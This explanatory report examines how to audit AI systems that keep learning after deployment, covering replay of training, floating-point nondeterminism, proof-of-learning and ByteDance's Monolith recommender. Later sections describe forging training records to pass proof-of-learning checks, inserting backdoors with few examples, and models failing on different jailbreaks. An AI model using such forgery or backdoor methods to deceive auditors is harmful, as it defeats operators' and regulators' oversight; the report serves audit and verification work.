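# Auditing AI systems that keep learning after deployment and cannot be rebuilt

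## How deployed AI systems change in use, and what an audit needs

Many AI systems in commercial use change after release. A music service adjusts its recommendation model to what listeners played in the past hour. An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) keeps notes from one job and reads them before the next. If a customer disputes a decision from last March, the version of the system that made it may no longer exist. Auditing such systems means working out what can still be learned about them, from which records and tests, and at what cost.

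Most of these systems are built on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs on example data closer to the desired ones. Serving means using the trained network to answer requests by turning each input into a prediction, a ranking or a text. Serving alone does not change the weights. In the simplest arrangement, a developer trains the network once, saves the weights in a file and copies the file to the serving machines. O'Reilly's *Continuous ML*, a chapter from a handbook for engineers, contrasts this with systems that take in new data as a stream or in periodic batches, train an updated version on it and deploy that version.

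### The deployed state

The deployed state is everything in the running system that shapes its output and can change. It includes the weights, embedding tables, which hold a learned list of numbers for each track, product or user, and memory stores, which hold text or data about earlier interactions. It also includes the indexes the system uses to look things up, and serving settings such as how much randomness a text generator uses.

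SONA, the recommender for the music-streaming service Yandex Music, keeps this state in several places. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), the served model takes a listener's history as input, proposes tracks as short codes and ranks them. A separate index maps the codes to tracks in the catalogue. The listening history is kept outside the model in two stores. One holds the long history, which Yandex rebuilds in batches. The other receives events directly from the live stream and keeps the last 72 hours, up to 1,000 events per user. The system merges the two whenever it needs a user's history, so skipping a song can change a listener's recommendations soon afterwards, even though the model's weights are the same.

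SONA is also trained to imitate the scores of a larger model, the Teacher Ranker, which Yandex refreshes every 24 hours. In the final configuration, the teacher does not handle listeners' requests, so it is not part of the deployed state. It is part of the update rule, the procedure that turns the current deployed state and new data into the next state, so an archive of the served model alone would omit it.

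A little notation makes the later arguments easier to follow. Let S(t) be the deployed state at time t, x a request, r the random numbers the system draws while answering, and F the serving program. The output is then

y = F(S(t), x, r).

If D(t) is the new data and U the update rule, the next state is

S(t+1) = U(S(t), D(t)).

In a frozen system S(t) equals S(0) for as long as the system is in service.

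### Four ways of changing

The simplest kind of change is periodic retraining from scratch, in which the developer discards the old weights and trains a new model on a fresh selection of data. *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a textbook, calls this stateless retraining and gives the example of a second model trained on 30 percent of the initial data and 70 percent of the most recent. The method is common with models built from decision trees, because their standard implementations cannot train an existing model further. The new model takes nothing directly from the old one, but the old model may still influence it through the data, since users can only click on what the old model showed them.

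Developers can also retrain from the previous weights, which the textbook calls stateful training and engineers often call a warm start. Tubi, a video-streaming service, does this with a model that ranks titles and search results. Salle, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *TubiFM* that a full training run takes about 22 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, and that Tubi retrains the model daily on recent viewing data. Starting from an existing checkpoint (a saved set of weights) lets Tubi train for fewer steps with comparable results in live use. However, Tubi's records of the latest run would not be enough for an auditor to account for the model, because today's weights may reflect viewing data that is not in today's training set.

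Online training on a live stream removes the separate retraining job. In SONA, a stream processor groups each listener's actions into sessions, waits at least 15 minutes for late information to arrive, and turns the sessions into training examples. A trainer processes these examples continuously. New weights reach the serving machines every 10 minutes, so Yandex can serve 144 different sets of weights in a day. The median delay between a listener's action and the arrival of a model trained on it is 45 minutes.

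Agent memory is text or data that an agent stores and reads in later sessions while the model's weights stay fixed. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that a project's tests only work when a certain database is running. The agent writes this in a notes file. A week later, it reads the file and starts the database before testing. Its behaviour has changed, but an auditor who compared the weights before and after would find no difference.

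One product can change in several of these ways at once and at different speeds. SONA's weights change every 10 minutes and its record of a user's recent listening changes with every event, while the codes it assigns to tracks stay fixed. A description like "the model on 3 March" may therefore be too imprecise to identify the version of the system that answered a particular request.

### What an audit is

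An audit checks a system against a standard, using evidence that another party can examine. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) value audits for independently verifying claims about a system's performance, fairness and reliability.

Without an agreed standard, evidence may not settle a dispute. Vadlamani and his co-authors recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positives were unevenly distributed across racial groups and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer, relying on the same underlying data, replied that the tool was fair by a different measure, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in each group.

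Access matters as much as the standard. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a company's own teams typically see the model's internals and training pipeline, trusted third parties see some of this, and outside researchers can usually only send inputs and observe outputs. When the system keeps changing, outside researchers are also limited to querying its current state, and only the operator could have saved earlier ones.

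Auditors have two tasks, and because the system keeps learning, evidence for one cannot replace evidence for the other. The first task is to explain a past decision, such as why the system refused a loan on 3 March. For this the auditor needs the state S(t) at the time of the decision, the request x and, if the system uses randomness, the value of r. The auditor can then reproduce the refusal and vary the request, for instance by changing only the applicant's postcode. The second task is to vouch for present behaviour across a range of requests, for instance that the error rates for two groups of applicants differ by less than a set limit. For this the auditor needs a representative set of tests and grounds for believing that the state under test is the one now in use.

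Reproducing an old decision and running new tests are both comparatively easy when a model is frozen and its weights file is archived. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence for a large language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the model is frozen before evaluation, users get the same model that evaluators tested. To check that the archived file matches the one on the serving machines, an auditor can compare their cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any byte of a file changes. The auditor can then use the archived file for both tasks, and the results stand until the next release.

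Even here, the operator must have kept the request, the serving settings and any documents the model looked up, as well as the weights file. Oxford AIGI adds that outsiders get little information about how often companies update the models they offer.

Once a system's state changes during use, the file from release day is no longer enough to establish how the system worked when it made a disputed decision or how it works now, because the file predates both. Oxford AIGI argues that an evaluation becomes less reliable as updates accumulate.

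### The dispute over "continual learning"

Such change is usually called continual learning, but writers disagree about what the term covers. Oxford AIGI uses it only for models whose weights change as they encounter new observations, without retraining from scratch. Its definition explicitly excludes retrieval, in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, and memory of earlier chats. On this view, ChatGPT isn't learning when it recalls a user's name, because it is only looking the name up.

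The line is drawn there because an operator can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that training has worked into the weights.

In 2026, some AI safety researchers used a wider definition, which counts an agent as a continual learner if it undergoes any lasting update during deployment, whether to its weights, its stored memories, its tools or the surrounding program that calls the model. A change is lasting if it survives long enough to be useful later, so even a very long working context can qualify as a weak form of continual learning. The argument for the wide definition is that developers do most of their safety training and testing before release, so those checks miss whatever an agent picks up afterwards, wherever the agent stores it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) also follows the wide usage, since its subtitle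 refers to continual learning for "Frozen-Weights Agents".

Oxford AIGI is right that the two kinds of change call for different repairs. People can also read a text memory, but not a set of weights. An auditor still has to examine memory, though, because the output depends on the whole of S(t). A loan refusal caused by a wrong note in memory harms the applicant just as much as one caused by a bad weight update. Notes are also easy to delete, which can make past behaviour harder to explain. An operator who deletes a harmful note fixes the system but may also destroy the only evidence of why it behaved as it did. For an audit, it is therefore more useful to define continual learning broadly, as any lasting change to a system's state that its use causes during deployment.

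### Which products learn from live use

As of late 2026, the clearest examples of products that update their weights from live use are recommenders and advertising systems. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes an advertising model at Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform, that trains continually on small batches of data and sends new parameters to the serving machines in real time. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar loop for advertising in live streams, in a system with more than 400 million daily users. *Memory Layer* (2026) reports a method for recommenders that copies changed rows of an embedding table from the trainer to the serving machines in about 20 seconds, down from about five minutes.

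These products suit the method because users constantly and effortlessly give feedback by playing, skipping or clicking, and because the items on offer keep changing.

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of October 2026, says that language models in general still "remain largely static" once deployed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* identifies catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites older abilities, as a main obstacle to continual learning. It judged the experimental models that do learn continually to be nowhere near the scale of a consumer product. At least one language product is an important exception. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor ships new weights for its coding model, trained on users' reactions, as often as every five hours.

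Research from November 2026 is still small in scale. Derehag (2026), in *Online Learning for LLMs*, used six recorded question-and-answer interactions to update an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Reusing the computation from serving cut total processing time by about a third, but it raised peak memory use on the serving machine from about 3 to 16 gibibytes, a considerable burden for anyone who serves many users at once.

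General-purpose assistants therefore mainly accumulate memory between releases, such as facts about the user, uploaded files and project notes. Their weights change when the company ships a new version, which it may have trained on feedback from users of the old one. Still, Cursor's practice shows why an auditor should not infer the update rule from the type of product. Two coding assistants can look alike to the user when one has week-old weights and the other has weights from that morning, so an auditor has to ask the operator how the system is updated.

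### A changed system or a changed world

A system's results can also get worse while its deployed state stays the same. One cause is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A pattern of card payments that was innocent last year may indicate fraud this year because criminals have changed their methods, and a frozen fraud detector will then make more mistakes. The mix of inputs can also shift, as when a shop gains customers in a new country. O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a textbook chapter, treats such shifts in the data as the reason for updating models.

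Auditors need to keep the two kinds of change apart, because they point to different faults. Write E(S, W) for the error rate of state S on data from period W. Between an earlier period 0 and a later period 1, the total change in the error rate splits into two parts:

E(S1, W1) − E(S0, W0) = [E(S0, W1) − E(S0, W0)] + [E(S1, W1) − E(S0, W1)].

The first bracket measures how changes in the world affect the error rate of a fixed system, and the second measures the effect of updating the system while the world is held fixed. Suppose the error rate was 5 percent in spring and is 9 percent in autumn. If the spring system has an error rate of 12 percent on the autumn data, changes in the world added 7 points and the updates removed 3. An auditor without a copy of the spring system sees only the net rise of 4 points and cannot tell this case from one in which the world did not change and the updates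 caused the whole rise.

A simpler check, which doesn't require an old copy of the system, is to send the same set of requests on two dates and compare the answers. Differences beyond the system's ordinary randomness show that its state has changed. Identical answers are weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a change may affect only requests outside the set.

The separation is never complete in a system that learns from its users. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people's behaviour can change in response to a system's outputs. A song may gain listeners partly because the recommender promoted it, and the recommender then trains on those plays. Yandex guards against one version of this loop by keeping traffic served by experimental models out of the training data.

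The comparison also depends on having data from the earlier period, which operators do not always keep. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations keep changing the conditions the model faces, while old ones remain in use. Methods that learned the new configurations while preserving performance on the old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives. These methods also appeal because industrial machines produce too much sensor data for a manufacturer to keep all of it and retrain repeatedly. An auditor at such a plant could compare old and new models on earlier conditions only if someone had set aside a sample of the earlier data and a copy of the earlier model.

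## When a running system can be rebuilt from code and data

An operator that kept no copy of last March's system may be able to rebuild it if it still has the code and data that produced it. Programmers often recover past states this way. *Versioning, Provenance, and Reproducability*, a set of slides for a Carnegie Mellon course, calls the method event sourcing. A program adds every change to a log instead of overwriting old records, and can later compute the state at any past moment from the changes logged up to then. For example, a bank can work out a customer's balance on 3 March from the deposits and withdrawals before that date. Learning systems can be rebuilt the same way, but this requires more than a list of transactions.

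### What replay needs

The update equation S(t+1) = U(S(t), D(t)) hides two things that matter here. Engineers change the program that carries out the updates, and the program may draw random numbers. With s_t for the deployed state after update number t, the fuller equation is

s_t = U(s_(t−1), e_t, c_t, r_t).

Here e_t is the event, or batch of events, that drives the update, and c_t is the code and configuration in use at the time. Randomness, r_t, includes random draws, such as the shuffling of examples, and chance differences in timing, such as which of two processors finishes first.

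The same equation produced the state s_(t−1) one step earlier, so s_t depends on the starting state s_0 and on every e, c and r since. To replay the system up to 3 March, an auditor needs the starting state, a complete log of events in the order the trainer used them, every version of the code and its settings, and the random draws or the seed (the number a program generates them from). The arithmetic must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result.

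Replaying a year of updates would also take more than five weeks, even at ten times the original speed. An operator with a saved copy from 1 March could start there and replay only the two days of updates since then.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which estimates how likely listeners are to play a certain song. Each event y is 1 for a play and 0 for a skip. After each event, the update rule moves w halfway towards y:

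w becomes w + 0.5(y − w).

Starting from w = 0, a play followed by a skip takes w to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If the skip comes first, w stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5, so the same two records give twice the estimate. Missing records also change the result. If the log of the first sequence is missing the skip, replay ends at 0.5 instead of 0.25, and if it is missing the play, replay ends at 0.

In this toy model, the effect of a mistake fades because each update halves the gap between the two runs, as long as the later events are the same in both. A gap of 0.25 shrinks to about 0.0002 after ten more updates. In a neural network, the gap need not shrink. Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, explain that slight deviations early in training can lead to very different models. A large network has many combinations of weights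 that fit the data about equally well, and the order of the updates strongly influences which one a run reaches.

### Three grades of success

A rebuilt state s′ can match the original state s to three different degrees:

- **Identical bits.** Every stored number is the same, so s′ = s. An auditor can confirm this by comparing hashes, provided that the operator recorded the hash of the original.
- **The same outputs on a test set.** For every request x in a set X, F(s′, x, r) = F(s, x, r). To check this, the auditor needs the original system's answers to those requests.
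- **The same distribution.** The states s and s′ are two draws from the range of outcomes that the same events and code produce when the randomness varies.

The grade an auditor needs depends on the question. CMU's slides cite a 2019 complaint by a software developer that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's representatives told her it was just the algorithm, and the company then raised her limit to match his. With a bit-identical state, an auditor could rerun her application with only her sex changed. A state that only comes from the same distribution might have given her a different limit in the first place, so it would be evidence about how the company's training process tends to treat such applicants, but not about why she got her limit.

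Matching outputs can also mislead because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the model that predicts clicks on Google's search ads. One version is first trained on many popular ads near the top of the page and wrongly learns that position drives clicks. Another is first trained on a few popular ads lower down and correctly learns that something else does, such as the ad's relevance to the search. Both predict the same click rates for these ads. Once deployed, the first will probably show fewer ads, because it undervalues good ones in low positions.

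Weights very close to the original's are not enough to show that a rebuilt state is correct. In *OpGuard*, which describes a debugging tool at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on closeness. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in one part of a network and a sign of a serious bug in another, so no single tolerance works everywhere.

An operator who calls a system "reproducible" may mean any of several things. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses "determinism" for getting the same result every time on the same machine and "reproducibility" for getting identical bits on different kinds of hardware. CMU's slides call exact repetition "replicability" and use "reproducibility" for a consistent result despite minor differences. AMD's guide for users of its processors, *Determinism and reproducibility*, treats seeded reproducibility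 and bitwise determinism as separate goals. An auditor should therefore ask which kind of reproducibility the operator has tested, and on which machines.

### Why the same sum can come out differently

Even a complete log is not enough if the arithmetic varies. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 and adds 0.004, the result, 1.004, rounds to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 has the same result, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total, 1.008, rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks,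 split a long sum into pieces, add up each piece in parallel and then combine the results. How they split it depends on the hardware, the software and the size of the job.

Tiny numerical differences can grow quickly. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran the same text through a language model twice, on a system they had built to give identical results. In one run they changed one input number for one token (a word or part of a word) by one rounding unit. The model's log-probabilities for the tokens that followed then differed between the two runs by 69 to 91 percent of the usual difference between two separate programs, one for training and one for generating text.

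Rounding also affects a model whose weights never change. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that varying server load is the main reason language models give different answers to the same request. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Changes in traffic alter the batch size, which alters the order of the additions. An auditor with the right weights and request may still get a slightly different answer because the other users' requests are missing. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), outputs can also differ between types and numbers of GPUs, even when the weights and software are the same and the model always picks the most probable token.

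### How replay fails in practice

Large systems train on many machines at once. Shamir and Lin report that Google's online recommenders apply updates in an order that is "only roughly chronological". In asynchronous training, a machine may also compute an update from weights that other machines have since changed. Suppose two machines both read w = 0 in the one-weight model. One handles a play and computes a change of +0.5, and the other handles a skip and computes a change of 0. After both changes, w is 0.5. If an auditor replays the log one event at a time, first the play and then the skip, w ends at 0.25, even though the log is complete and in the right order. An exact replay would also need a record of which weights each machine had read.

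Records also go missing. ByteDance's recommender Monolith tolerates the loss of some updates when a machine fails. Operators also discard data deliberately. Anil and colleagues judged that keeping all of Google's ad-click data was not worth the cost, because extra data eventually adds almost nothing to accuracy. Sampling cut the training data for any period to less than a quarter of the original. The sampling is pseudo-random, so it can be repeated exactly, but an old model may still reflect periods whose data the company no longer holds. Users may also have a legal right to have their records deleted.

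Labels, the outcomes a model learns from, can arrive late. A shop may learn a week after showing an advertisement that the customer bought the product. Suppose w is 0.5 and the system first counts the advertisement as a failure, which lowers w to 0.25. When the purchase arrives as a correction, w rises to 0.625. But the shop's database now contains only the final label, a success, and replaying that label moves w from 0.5 to 0.75. The log must therefore keep each label as the trainer used it, along with any later correction.

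Software and hardware change too. Donaghy and colleagues list several ways in which processors' results can differ. Some processors multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round after each step. Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. The same seed can also give different random numbers on different makers' chips. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeating a training run bit for bit, tells users to uninstall a particular attention library and set several environment variables. The configuration c_t therefore has to include installed packages and system settings as well as the developer's own code.

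Keeping all this fixed works, at least for running a trained model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical outputs when the GPU type, software, number format and division of work between GPUs all stayed the same, although some models that stored their weights as integers still varied. An auditor investigating an old decision may therefore also need to find the same type of GPU.

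A replay can miss errors caused by hardware faults and rare bugs. In one training run on a thousand GPUs at ByteDance, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps, and expert developers spent five days on the problem without making progress. Zhou and colleagues trace it to a timing error that altered a few rows of an embedding table when rare patterns of text came up. Their tool has also found more than 21 cases of silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without warning. If such a fault caused a disputed decision, a replay on sound hardware would produce the state the system should have had, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

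### How far two trainings diverge

Google's advertising engineers had to deal with these differences because new models that looked better in experiments sometimes lost their advantage when retrained for production. Shamir and Lin measured the problem by training the same model twice and comparing its predictions for each example. Their relative prediction difference is

Δ = (1/T) Σ 2|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

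where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' predictions for an example and T is the number of examples. If one model predicts that 10 percent of users will click on an ad and the other predicts 12 percent, the difference for that example is 2/11, or about 18 percent.

In one production system, the average difference was 17 percent. Averaging the predictions of three networks lowered it to 12 percent. Shamir and Lin then changed the networks' activation function, a simple formula that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. Rounding off the corner reduces the number of separate solutions that training can reach, and it lowered the difference to 7.5 percent with a single network. In another system, the difference fell from 20 to 10 percent.

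These were large improvements for Google, but a 7.5 percent difference is still far from a bit-for-bit match, and more training data does not eliminate it. *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) found the same problem in even the simplest models when the order of the examples varied. Those models were equally accurate, so an auditor cannot confirm a rebuild by checking that its accuracy matches the original's.

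More recent work finds large differences in language models too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often billion-parameter models refused each of several thousand harmful requests, then calculated the correlation between models, where 1 means perfect agreement. Models that shared an initial training run but went through safety training in a different order had a correlation of 0.984. Models from separate initial runs on the same data, with different seeds, had a correlation of only 0.811.

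Chang and colleagues then repeated one of the original runs twice, with the same seed, data and starting weights. The new models agreed with the original and with each other only slightly more than models trained from different seeds did. Variations in GPU arithmetic were the only source of difference between the two repeats. For this kind of behaviour, recording the seed would have been almost no help to an auditor unless the arithmetic was also deterministic.

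Developers still have to allow for such noise. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposed changes to an industrial ranking model over 131 rounds. Each round trained seven candidates together with a "variance probe". A candidate had to clear a threshold of 0.0005 on the error measure to count as a win.

### Feedback and data that nobody can generate again

A recommender's training data depends on its own earlier outputs. If y_t is what the system showed and h_t is everything about the user's situation at that moment, the next event is

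e_t = G(y_t, h_t),

and y_t in turn depends on s_(t−1). Two models that start slightly apart therefore collect different data, and Shamir and Lin report that this gradually widens the gap between them.

For example, suppose the service in the one-weight model recommends the song only while w is at least 0.3. After a play and then a skip, w is 0.25, so the service stops recommending the song and gets no more feedback on it. After a skip and then a play, w is 0.5 and the song stays. If the next listener plays it, w rises to 0.75. The order of two events can therefore determine whether the song disappears or gains listeners.

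Feedback does not prevent exact replay if the operator kept the log, because replay uses users' recorded reactions. If the log is gone, the operator cannot recreate it, since the same people would have to see the same recommendations in the same circumstances, without remembering the first time. Simulated users might give plausible data, and so perhaps a state from roughly the right distribution, but not the original state.

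Even with a perfect log, an auditor cannot determine what would have happened if the system had been different. Suppose an auditor suspects that fake plays on Monday made a song popular. The auditor can delete the fake plays and run the update rule over the rest of the week's log. But Tuesday's log still contains real plays by people who saw the song only because of Monday's fraud. The resulting state therefore differs from the one that a week without the fake plays would have produced, and nobody has a record of how listeners would have behaved in that week.

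### Is replay only an engineering cost?

Most of the obstacles described so far involve record-keeping or arithmetic, and engineers can work on both. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on what reproducibility should mean for open AI models, calls bit-exact reproducibility "a *tractable engineering problem*" rather than a fundamental limit.

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, a language model with 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs 1,000 times in a row, although throughput fell by about 61.5 percent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a further version cut the performance overhead to 34.35 percent. It also describes two separate runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that produced identical curves.

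Zhu and colleagues report that forcing programs to add numbers in a fixed order can reduce training throughput by up to 91 percent. Their system avoids most of this slowdown by no longer splitting some sums and by using integers for others, since integers give the same total in any order. A training step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as normal. However, the software needed about 43,000 lines of code, and its guarantee covers only the model's predictions. The calculations that update the weights can still vary with how the work is divided between GPUs, so the method does not yet make all of training replayable.

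OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, can be rebuilt from its code and data. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about 28 days. Every operation follows a fixed order. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the list of source files, so changing the number of machines does not affect it. The team published the data and code, saved the model every 100 steps and recorded a hash at every step. When technical problems forced them to restart from an earlier save, they could check that the repeated steps produced the same hashes. Anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary GPU, a standard processor or an Apple computer.

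Training OPEN-1B took about five times as long as it would have with optimised standard software. Calculating the hashes alone added about six seconds to each step, which typically took 28 seconds for most of the run. Partly because of this slowdown, the team trained on a tenth as much data as the makers of a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower on most benchmarks.

Some researchers doubt that such methods suit working systems. In 2022, Shamir and Lin wrote that enforcing determinism was "not an option" with the huge datasets of practical recommenders. Zhou and colleagues still consider that complete determinism would take too many resources in production, if it is possible at all. But they got many more training runs to match bit for bit than they had expected, including runs several code revisions apart. They add that training is easier to repeat than most software because its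 inputs come from fixed datasets rather than unpredictable user requests.

A live recommender doesn't start with a fixed dataset, but its operators could create one by logging each event exactly as the trainer uses it. The objection is therefore largely right about future systems whose operators plan for replay, although none of these demonstrations involved a recommender learning from millions of live users.

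Deterministic software helps much less with systems already in use. If it is installed in December, it cannot recover the order in which a GPU added numbers in March. An auditor would get repeatable results from the new software, but they might not match the original results.

### Proving how a model was trained

Replay can also help outsiders check an operator's account of how a model came about. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and records the data used in between. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that a verifier then repeats some of the recorded steps. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), the verifier accepts a step if the result is close enough to the weights that the developer saved:

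‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε,

where s is the saved state, s′ is the verifier's result and ε is the largest difference allowed.

Verification needs this tolerance because the verifier's machine may round differently, but the tolerance also lets a dishonest developer hide small changes. If w is 0.25 and ε is 0.01, the developer could secretly train on one more record with the value 0.26, moving w to 0.255, and the verifier would accept the result.

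A false history can also lead to exactly the right weights. In the one-weight model, w = 0.5 could come from a skip followed by a play or from a single play, so an operator could deny that the skip happened. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* describes the same problem in real networks, where a training record that includes a person's data and one that leaves it out can both lead to the same model.

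*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* presents attacks that always produce a false record that the original test accepts. It adds that proving a better test secure would require solving open problems in the theory of learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that some false proofs take little compute to make, and that nobody has shown how to keep the method practical for the largest models. A later scheme fixes the starting weights and the data order and checks whether the model has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on, but its designers tested it only against single attacks, not combinations.

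Exact replay reduces the tolerance, ε, to zero in OPEN-1B, so even a one-bit difference exposes a false step. This matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few training examples can be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Verifiers still have to check the step that was changed. If a developer tampered with one of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps and verifiers checked 1,000 at random, they would have about a 1.2 percent chance of finding it. The team therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run.

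These schemes require an operator to give verifiers access to the saved states, the code and the training data, which for a recommender consists of people's private viewing or shopping histories. A successful replay proves only that the declared events lead to the declared weights. An operator could have invented some of the events before training on them, and the hashes would still match.

### What was lost and what was never kept

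An auditor who arrives too late can recover neither a lost random seed nor a lost user reaction. But the operator could have kept the seed, along with the software versions, the order of the updates and the labels as they stood at the time. A contract or a regulator can require such records in advance.

An auditor can occasionally recover a missing state by working backwards. In the one-weight model, the previous weight is 2w − y, so if the current weight is 0.25 after a final skip, the previous weight was 0.5. Real systems usually round the weights after each update, as OPEN-1B does. Several earlier states can then lead to the same later one, and the auditor cannot tell which of them occurred.

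Code and data cannot regenerate users' reactions or the effects of hardware faults. An operator can only preserve them, by logging the reactions as they happen and saving the state that the faults altered. Nobody can record how users would have behaved under a system that never ran.

If the operator has the logged events and the code but cannot reproduce the original arithmetic, an auditor can still retrain the model many times and count how often it makes the disputed decision. If 20 independently retrained models all refuse the same loan, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 86 percent of such retrainings would produce a model that refuses it. This test requires 20 training runs and assumes the logged events are accurate. It does not show whether the lost model refused the loan for the same reason.

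## Recommender systems that train while they serve

Retraining a model 20 times is rarely practical for a large recommender, whose weights can fill several terabytes and change every minute. An auditor of such a system depends mostly on the copies and logs that the operator happened to keep. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail what these might be. Monolith is ByteDance's system for ranking items such as short videos and advertisements, and the company uses it in its commercial product BytePlus Recommend.

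### From a click to new weights

Monolith's weights consist of embedding tables and dense weights. The embedding tables have one row for each ID, such as a user's or a video's, and take up most of the model's memory. The dense weights belong to the neural network that combines these rows into a prediction. Each request reads only the rows for the IDs it involves, but uses all the dense weights.

When Monolith recommends a video, it logs the model's inputs in one queue and the user's actions, such as a click or a like, in another. A program called the joiner pairs them using a key unique to each request. Since some actions arrive days later, the joiner keeps recent inputs in memory and older ones on disk until an action arrives. It writes the training examples to a third queue, and another program copies them to long-term storage for later retraining.

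Worker machines read the finished examples as they arrive and update the weights on a group of training servers. A separate group of serving servers holds the copy of the weights used to respond to users. Monolith keeps a list of the rows that have changed since the last push and sends only those to the serving servers, about once a minute. Sending the whole copy each time would strain the network, and the serving servers would need room for two models at once. In Liu and colleagues' example, 100,000 rows change in a minute and each has 1,024 four-byte numbers, so the push is about 400 megabytes. The dense weights change more slowly, and Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest.

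Some IDs never get a row. Monolith ignores an ID until it has appeared a set number of times, and it also filters new IDs at random to save memory. If an ID stays inactive for long enough, Monolith deletes its row. *Kraken* (Xie, Ren and colleagues, 2020) explains how such a random filter works in a system at Kuaishou. Each time an unknown ID appears, the system gives it a row with probability p, so an ID needs 1/p appearances on average. If p is 0.1, about 35 percent of IDs still have no row after ten appearances. Two new users with the same ten actions may therefore get different recommendations, and an auditor could not tell from their histories which one had a row.

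### A served model with parts of different ages

At 3 p.m., a Monolith serving server uses embedding rows that are about a minute behind the training servers, together with dense weights from the last daily push. Write E(t) for the rows on the training servers at time t and W(t) for the dense weights. If the daily push happens at midnight, the served state is roughly

S(15:00) = (E(14:59), W(00:00)).

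The training servers never held this combination. At midnight they had the midnight rows with the midnight dense weights, and by 14:59 training had updated both. Liu and colleagues noticed no clear loss of quality from the mismatch.

The saved copies do not match either. Monolith takes a snapshot of the training servers once a day, and a snapshot from time s contains E(s) and W(s). Even if Monolith takes it at midnight, just as it pushes the dense weights, an auditor who loads it to examine a 3 p.m. recommendation will have the right dense weights but an outdated row for every user and video active since then. The following night's snapshot will have the wrong dense weights as well as the wrong rows.

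### What fresh updates are worth

Companies accept this because fresh weights predict better. Liu and colleagues measured the benefit with the AUC, a standard score for how well a model ranks. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example in which the user clicked than to a randomly chosen one in which the user did not. Guessing gets 50 percent, and a perfect model gets 100 percent.

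Researchers trained a model on five days of public ad-click data from the advertising company Criteo, then simulated live use on the next two days. One copy stayed unchanged. Another kept training and sent its new weights to a serving copy at fixed intervals. The average AUC was 79.66 with five-hour intervals, 79.78 with hourly ones and 79.80 with half-hourly ones, while the unchanged copy scored about 79.4 throughout. Compared with the unchanged copy, half-hourly updates put about 37 more of every 10,000 pairs of a clicked and an unclicked ad in the right order. Five-hour updates achieved about two-thirds of that gain, and moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points of AUC.

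The difference was much larger in the live test, where online training raised the AUC of one of ByteDance's advertising models by 14.0 to 18.1 percent on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues do not say how often ByteDance retrained the batch model in this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain would have come from less frequent updates, such as daily ones, instead of updates every minute.

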